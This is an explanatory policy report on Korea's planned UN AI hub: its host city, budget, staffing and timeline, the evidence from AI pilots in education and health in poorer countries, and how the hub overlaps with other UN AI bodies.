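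The fund also lacked automatic immunity in the countries where it financed projects, because it is not part of the UN. It had to seek separate agreements, which many governments were slow to sign. The AI hub should have less trouble with this if UN agencies run its projects abroad, since most of these agencies already have legal protection and local offices.

Breeze in Busan treats the fund as evidence that Korea knows how to host a serious institution, which seems fair. But if the government chooses a site in February and then moves as quickly as it did for the fund, the hub will open around April 2028 rather than in 2027.

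The hub could open faster than the fund did, because it will probably be much smaller and the agencies do not have to build an institution from nothing. But when the fund chose Songdo, it had one board and an agreed purpose, and Korea already had a building for it. The hub involves nine agencies, each with its own governing body, and their working groups still have to decide where to start. If the hub takes as long as the fund did to go from signing to opening, Korea and the agencies would have to sign an agreement by about June for it to open by December 2027.

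### Which city will get it?

The science ministry and the National Information Society Agency, a public body that advises on digital policy, are running the selection with the 500 million won that the National Assembly approved in April. ETNews reported in June that the government was also setting up an organisation for the work and expected cities across the country to compete.

Incheon expects the government to invite bids in December, receive proposals in January 2027 and choose a winner around February, 김 reported on 25 November. There was no public sign of the invitation by early December. If Incheon's forecast is right, cities will have only a few weeks to finish their proposals.

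Incheon is preparing early and plans to launch a council of companies, universities, research institutes and public agencies on 16 December to support its bid. Its four groups cover AI companies, cooperation with universities, trials in public services, and the spread of new technology. The operators of Incheon's airport and seaport would help provide places to test AI.

Some of Incheon's plan could be useful to the UN. The WFP, for example, might use the port to test software that predicts when food shipments will be late. But much of the plan is about helping local companies, and the agencies may care more about whether the building is secure and has enough electricity for servers, and whether staff can find schools for their children.

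The city does well on some of these points. Songdo already hosts the Green Climate Fund, the World Bank's centre and several small UN offices, so local officials have long experience with international staff. The country's main airport is close by. But Songdo is a long journey from the ministries and embassies in Seoul, and the fund's hiring problems show that a modern office district does not appeal to everyone.

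Goyang, the other city with a publicly reported bid, is closer to central Seoul and has the country's largest exhibition centre. The IOM, one of the nine agencies, set up a migration research and training centre there in 2009. Other cities may bid once they see the rules. Busan would be an obvious candidate, since it is a major port and Korea's second-largest city.

The government might divide the hub between several places to reduce political disappointment. A training site could operate away from the main office, but spreading a small joint team across the country would defeat the purpose of having one.

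It would also be sensible to involve the agencies before announcing the winning city. If security staff from the WHO or the UNHCR inspect the building only afterwards and find it unsuitable, Korea will have to pay for changes or reopen the contest. Announcing first would strengthen the agencies' bargaining position, because the government would not want to disappoint the winning city.

### What is in the budget?

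In May, officials were still discussing whether to put the hub's costs in the 2027 budget. By September, the science ministry's budget proposal included 1.17 trillion won (about $780 million at April's exchange rate) for an "AI inclusive society", which covers the hub, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. The hub accounts for only part of that money, which also pays to expand universities that specialise in AI and to create graduate schools where students work with industry.

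Press accounts give no separate budget figure for the hub. Money Today's *'AI Budget Plan' Drafted by Government* (2026) lists several new AI projects, from 250 billion won for a public AI service down to 55 billion won for robotics and other "physical AI" research, but does not include the hub. The hub may be too small to list, or the ministry may not have counted it as a new technology project.

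The National Assembly passed the final budget on 2 December. It gave the science ministry 29.7 trillion won, 81.5 billion won more than the government had requested, according to *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입* (박, 2026). The AI allocation stayed at the proposed 9.4 trillion won, so the hub's share probably remained in the budget, but neither that report nor *내년 과기정통부 예산 29.7조원...AI･첨단과학기술 본격 투자* (연, 2026) mentions it.

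By a rough calculation, staffing the hub could cost less than 2% of the 1.17 trillion won under the heading it belongs to. If each of the nine agencies sent three people and the joint team had another 23, the hub would have 50 staff. At $250,000 each per year including benefits, which is plausible for experienced international staff, they would cost $12.5 million a year, or about 19 billion won. UN agencies also usually charge donors between 7% and 13% for administration, which could add more than $1 million.

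The hub's computing power could cost more than its staff. The ministry's proposal sets aside 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's next-generation AI processors, mainly so that Korean developers can build models that compete with the world's best. Letting the hub use a few of these might be cheaper than buying separate ones for it. But the agencies' data would then be on Korean government equipment, so they would need strong guarantees about who could see it.

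The hub also needs money after 2027. Specialists are unlikely to move their families to Korea for a job funded for one year, and agencies often cannot offer a contract until they have the money. The Assembly votes on the budget every year, but the government could promise support for several years, as it did with the Green Climate Fund, or pay some of the money into a trust fund at the start.

The hub appears to have drawn no prominent criticism in the National Assembly. The public debate has been about what the AI budget will do for Korean business. After the vote, executives and academics urged the government to buy more Korean AI and make sure that small companies got a share of the money, according to *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 2026). One company head wanted the government to judge the spending by how many firms grew because of AI. By that standard, a hub that helped clinics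 in Malawi but won no contracts for Korean companies would count as a failure.

### Who would work there?

The Asia Business Daily reported in May that the government and the UN were negotiating how many people the agencies would send and what share of the staff would be Korean. It gave no numbers, and the two sides have not announced a deal since.

A fairly high Korean share would be normal for some jobs. UN offices usually hire accountants, drivers and administrative assistants locally, and Korea has plenty of good engineers. The government might also lend civil servants or pay for young Koreans to work at the hub for a few years, as many donors do at UN agencies.

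A fixed share of the senior posts would be more awkward. The UN Charter requires the organisation to put competence and integrity first when hiring and to recruit from as many countries as possible. Staff must not take instructions from any government, and the other agencies have similar rules. A Korean director chosen in an open competition could be independent, but one the government had effectively appointed would have trouble convincing other countries of their independence.

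The agencies should look especially closely at who controls data and purchasing. An engineer on leave from a Korean software company, for example, should not decide whether the hub buys that company's product. The hub should also recruit people who have run public services in poorer countries and can judge early whether a tool would work there.

### What "soon" could mean

In October the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the hub would launch soon, but the city, the legal agreement and the staffing were still unsettled, and the Assembly had not yet passed the budget. 박 reports no date. Bae may have meant an official launch, such as a signing ceremony or the appointment of a preparatory team, which could happen within months.

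A temporary office would be the quickest way to start the hub's work. The agencies could send a few staff to rented rooms in Seoul or Songdo, perhaps under an agreement with one lead agency, while lawyers worked on the permanent arrangement. The staff could run courses and plan the first projects but should keep sensitive data out of the office until its legal protection was clear.

This would let the government say, with some truth, that it had opened the hub in 2027. It should not rush the host country agreement to make the opening look more complete, because the agencies will find it harder to insist on better rules for data or hiring once they have signed a lease and moved staff.

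## What could the hubs change for poorer countries and for AI governance?

The hubs could help poorer countries choose AI tools, test them and train people to run them. They can do much less about the lack of electricity and internet access, which keeps most people in the poorest countries from using AI. Trials in schools and clinics have had promising results, but most lasted only a few weeks or months and had more support than a national service would get. The UN hub would play a small part in AI governance, because its published plans are about using AI and do not cover testing or restraining the most advanced models.

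### How wide is the gap?

ITU (2026) estimates that 32% of people in low-income countries use the internet, compared with 93% in high-income countries. ITU counts anyone who has been online in the past three months, so the figures include people who occasionally send a message from a borrowed phone. Worldwide, 2 billion people are offline.

When the Digital Knowledge Center opened in December 2025, the World Bank said that fewer than 1% of people in low-income countries used generative AI, such as chatbots that produce text or images. The share is probably higher now, since chatbot use has grown quickly. The figure also leaves out people who benefit from AI without using it themselves, such as a patient whose nurse uses it to check an X-ray.

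Computing power is scarce too. At the September conference in Seoul, the African Development Bank's president, Sidi Ould Tah, said Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people but less than 2% of the world's data centre capacity, according to allAfrica's *KOAFEC 2026* (2026). Equatorial Guinea's deputy finance minister told the conference that data centres abroad hold 80% of Africa's data, and that Africa "pays dearly for this".

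The table uses ITU's figures for 2026. The last column suggests how a hub could work around each gap.

| What ITU counts | Low-income countries | High-income countries | What a hub could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who use the internet | 32% | 93% | Build tools that work offline or through a nurse, teacher or farm adviser |
| People aged 10 and over who own a mobile phone | 57% | Over 95% | Put the tool in a clinic or school |
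| People within reach of a 5G signal | 4% | 86% | Choose tools that run on older networks |
| Monthly mobile data per subscription | 3.4 GB | 20 GB | Favour text and voice over video |

Limited 5G coverage matters least, because a text-based tool can run on 3G, and 97% of the world's people live within reach of at least a 3G signal. Price is a bigger obstacle. In the least developed countries, the median mobile data plan costs 6.1% of average income, about three times the international target of 2%. A pilot that pays for its users' data can hide this problem, and users may drop out when the grant ends.

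None of these workarounds brings electricity or a signal to villages that lack them. Nearly 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity. The World Bank and the African Development Bank aim to connect 300 million of them by 2030, mostly through ordinary energy projects. Those projects will do far more for people who are offline than the banks' AI offices will.

Korea has also offered African countries help with infrastructure. At the September conference, Koo presented a "K-AI Package" that combines data centres, energy and internet connections with AI services for farming, health and transport. The government also promised a technology training institute in Tanzania and vouchers that let African start-ups use cloud computing. The vouchers could help quickly, since start-ups can rent processors long before a new data centre is finished, but they will need paying customers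 by the time their vouchers run out.

### Does AI improve services?

The World Bank has run one of the few careful trials of generative AI in a poorer country, described in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025). In June and July 2024, its researchers organised after-school English sessions at nine public secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria.

Students, typically aged 15, attended twelve 90-minute sessions, working in pairs at a computer with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then used OpenAI's GPT-4 model. Teachers supplied the opening prompt and kept students on task, but did not teach the lesson. The prompts instructed the chatbot to act as a tutor and avoid simply giving answers.

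The researchers used a lottery to give places to 657 of the 1,328 students who had signed up. The other 671 carried on with their normal classes. At the end, the lottery winners scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. A gain of that size would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. The gain in English alone was 0.24 standard deviations.

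The winners also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher in their school's own English exam. This result is the more convincing one because the exam covered material from outside the programme and the schools ran it independently. For comparison, the median gain in trials of education programmes in low- and middle-income countries is about 0.10 standard deviations.

The trial has several weaknesses:

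- Only 64% of the winners and 50% of the others took the final test. The researchers recalculated the effect under cautious assumptions about the missing students, and it stayed positive.
- The comparison group got no extra lessons. Part of the gain may therefore come from up to 18 more hours of supervised English, which a good textbook might also have provided.
- A third of the sample came from one school. Without it, the gain falls to 0.16 and the statistical evidence becomes much weaker.
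- Students with better earlier marks or from better-off homes gained more, so the programme could widen some gaps inside a school.

A World Bank team has since re-run the calculations and confirmed them, according to the *Reproducibility package for From Chalkboards To Chatbots* (World Bank, 2025). This rules out some errors in the analysis, but only a new trial can show whether the programme works in another city.

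De Simone and colleagues also estimate the effect of a full school year. Each session a student attended was associated with a gain of about 0.031 standard deviations, so 72 sessions would produce a gain of 2.2. That would be slightly more than the two standard deviations that the psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported for one-to-one human tutoring in 1984, a result later studies have rarely come close to. The estimate assumes that the gain per session stays the same all year, so it is too uncertain for a finance ministry to base its budget on.

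Other trials suggest that a tool's design matters a great deal. In Ghana, De Simone and colleagues report, students who could use an AI maths tutor on a phone for an hour a week gained 0.36 standard deviations more than students without it. In Türkiye, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave some secondary school students an ordinary chatbot for maths practice. These students solved more practice problems than their classmates but scored 17% lower on a later exam without the chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

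There is less evidence from health care. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on a tool that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, with and without the tool. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. But the study found no statistically significant difference in how patients felt afterwards. Many people who visit a clinic recover anyway, so a larger study might still find a benefit. OpenAI had an interest in the result, which is a good reason for the WHO or a university to repeat the study.

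Weather forecasting may offer the cheapest way to reach many people. In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers AI-based forecasts of when the monsoon would arrive. Farmers need only a basic phone to receive a text message, because the computing happens elsewhere. In an earlier trial in 250 villages in the Indian state of Telangana, farmers acted on forecasts made by older methods. Those who learned that the rains would come later than they had expected planted less land. How much the AI forecasts benefited the 38 million farmers is less clear.

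### What happens when a pilot grows?

A programme can work in a trial and fail when a government takes it over. In Kenya, Bold and colleagues (2018) tested hiring extra teachers on short contracts. Pupils' scores rose in schools where a charity ran the programme but not where the government ran it, partly because of late salaries and weak supervision.

The Nigerian programme had advantages that a national version would lack. The researchers chose schools that already had computer labs, and trained monitors recorded attendance and problems at each session. Even so, power cuts and internet failures were common, and many students struggled at first to create accounts. Only about half of the eligible students had signed up.

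Even if the chatbot is free, the equipment could be expensive. A group of 30 students working in pairs needs 15 computers. At $400 each, a country with 2,000 schools that have no lab would pay $12 million, not including solar panels and repairs. It would also have to replace the computers every few years.

Microsoft can also replace the model behind Copilot or start charging for it, and a school might not know until lessons go wrong. Newer models are usually more capable, but they could also do a student's homework more readily. Someone should repeat the main tests after each large change.

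A hub would be well placed to do this for several countries at once. It could also run the second trial of a promising tool, with ordinary ministry staff in charge and no visiting researchers to fix the computers. A government considering borrowing money for a national service would learn more from such a trial than from a new invention.

### The UN's other AI bodies

Korea's hub would join a crowded field. The table covers the existing bodies closest to it.

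| Body | What it does | Overlap with Korea's hub |
|---|---|---|
| AI for Good | ITU platform with an annual summit in Geneva, courses and dozens of UN partners | Moderate: training and contacts |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts assess the evidence on AI's benefits and risks | Small: the panel could use results from the hub's trials |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Governments, companies and others discuss how to govern AI | Small: the hub could supply practical examples |
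| UN computing centre's AI Hub | Gives UN agencies shared tools, a place to test AI and training | Large |
| AI Hub for Sustainable Development, Rome | Supports African AI companies with computing power and business partners | Moderate: pilots and start-ups in Africa |

In the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement of September 2024, governments agreed to create the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. In August 2025, the General Assembly set out how both would work. The panel's members began a three-year term on 12 February 2026, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). They report on the evidence and do not make rules.

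Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* lists safe AI, human rights, open-source software and the gap between rich and poor countries among the Dialogue's topics. The Dialogue first met in Geneva for two days in July 2026. Its two chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary in September.

The next chairs will have to get governments to agree on priorities, which is harder than collecting their views. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out that including every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but also makes it difficult for them to agree on more than the minimum they will all accept.

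In October, the president of the General Assembly chose Korea's UN ambassador, Cha Ji-hoon, to co-chair the next session of the global AI governance dialogue with the ambassador of Saint Kitts and Nevis, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026). (Cha Ji-ho, the lawmaker who helped plan the hub, is a different person.) The session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

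The appointment gives Korea a say in the agenda and regular contact with governments that might use the hub, but not control over the outcome. A chair who used the session to advertise a Korean project would soon lose the other members' trust. Cha could more usefully ask poorer countries what help they want and pass the answers to the hub's working groups.

Governments also have options outside the UN. Mills reports that China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Xi Jinping had promoted in Gyeongju, started in July 2026 with 29 signatories. A health ministry in a poorer country could soon receive invitations from Beijing, Seoul, Rome and Geneva but have only a few officials who know enough about AI to answer them.

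### Would the hub test or restrain advanced models?

The hub's published roles cover adoption, standards and shared tools. They do not include testing the most powerful AI models for dangerous abilities, limiting what companies may build, or investigating accidents. The hub's guidelines could still make AI safer to use. For example, a rule that a nurse must confirm an AI tool's dose before giving a drug might save lives, but it would not show whether the underlying model could help someone attack a power grid.

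Testing for that kind of danger requires specialists, secure computers and close access to the companies' models. Governments began to set up a separate system for this testing in Seoul in May 2024, when ten countries and the European Union agreed to work towards a network of AI safety institutes. No low-income country signed the agreement. According to UKTIN's *Global leaders agree launch first international network AI Safety Institutes*, the signatories planned to align their research, standards and testing. Korea opened its own institute that November.

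The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wants the UN to do more, and he called for worldwide controls on AI when he opened the Dialogue in July. On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, he asked governments to create a shared framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, Xinhua reported. He also said countries needed comparable evaluations and a better ability to check whether AI systems work safely in local conditions. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so pursuing the idea will be up to his successor.

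The hub would be well suited to testing AI in local conditions. A medical chatbot that answers well in English may give dangerous advice in Hausa or Khmer, and its developer may never have tested it in those languages. The hub could recruit nurses who speak them, write realistic questions with the nurses, and publish how often each model gives harmful advice. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said at the summit that a country unable to understand and regulate AI cannot protect its people. Published results would help small regulators that cannot afford their own laboratories.

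The agencies also have some power as customers. If nine of them refused to buy a model until its developer disclosed its safety tests and promised to report serious failures, the developer might agree. But their orders are small compared with those of large companies, so such a demand would influence the terms of sale much more than the pace of AI research.

Kim Dong-hwan, who runs the Korean AI company 42Maru, wrote in ETNews that countries should use the hub to discuss criteria for checking AI safety and rules for high-impact systems. They could, but the scientific panel, the Dialogue and the safety institutes already deal with much of this. The hub would contribute more by bringing them evidence from clinics and schools.

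### Does the UN need another hub?

A shared centre could save the agencies a lot of work. Suppose all nine want software to transcribe spoken Hausa. If each assigned two specialists for three months, the total would be 54 months of work. A shared team might need 12 months of work to test the software properly, and each agency another month to adapt it, which would bring the total to 21 months and save 33.

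Coordination also takes staff time. If each of the nine agencies had one employee spend half their time attending the hub's meetings and writing its reports, that would take 54 months of work a year. With these invented numbers, the hub would have to complete at least two such projects a year to save more staff time than it used.

The strongest reason for doubt is that the UN already has something similar. In 2025, the UN International Computing Centre (UNICC) launched an AI Hub with a training academy and a "sandbox" where agencies can try out AI tools securely and reuse one another's data and models. UNICC's *A New Artificial Intelligence Hub to Accelerate AI Deployment* (2025) lists avoiding duplication among the hub's aims. The hub is very similar to the joint platform that Korea's negotiators proposed as their first stage.

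The hub could also interfere with work on international technical standards, which ITU, ISO and the IEC already write. At a summit in Seoul in December 2025, the three bodies promised to work together on AI, according to ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025). The hub would do better to tell them where existing standards fail in poorer countries. For example, a medical records standard that requires a constant internet connection is of little use to a clinic that gets online once a day.

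Breeze in Busan argues that Korea's best opportunity is in applied work such as training, pilot projects and coordination, since Geneva already has the main forums. That seems right for training and pilot projects but less convincing for coordination, because the UN has both its catalogue of AI projects and a portal that helps agencies find gaps and overlaps in their digital work.

It would be sensible for Korea to pay UNICC to extend its existing platform and put some UNICC staff in the new hub, instead of building a second platform. The money saved could fund trials in countries that want them. Neither the scientific panel nor the Dialogue was set up to run such trials. The Korean government would have a less visible project, but the agencies would need to learn only one system.

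Before building any platform of its own, the hub should explain what UNICC's cannot do. Good reasons might include more computing power or links to the development banks. Korea's offer to pay would not be a good enough reason, because somebody also has to maintain the platform after Korea's priorities change.

### How to judge the hubs

Kim Dong-hwan predicts that people will judge the UN hub by the problems it solves rather than by how powerful its models are. That is a good standard, and the hub and the banks' AI offices could make it measurable by publishing a few figures every year:

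- How many tools are still in use two years after their grant ended, and who now pays for them.
- How much services improved compared with similar places that did not get the tool, with failed trials included.
- What share of the money and staff time went to low-income countries, since pilots are easier to run in places with good internet.
- Whether women, rural families and people without phones benefited as much as everyone else.
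- How many tools an agency adopted that another agency had built.
- How many serious errors users reported, and how long it took to fix them.

Each hub should set its targets before the first pilot starts, or it will be tempted to judge the pilot by whichever results turn out well. For a school programme like the one in Nigeria, a hub might promise to repeat the trial in three countries, give the comparison group the same number of extra lessons without AI, and test the students again a year later. If the students who used AI learned no more than the comparison group, the hub should say so and recommend the cheaper lessons.
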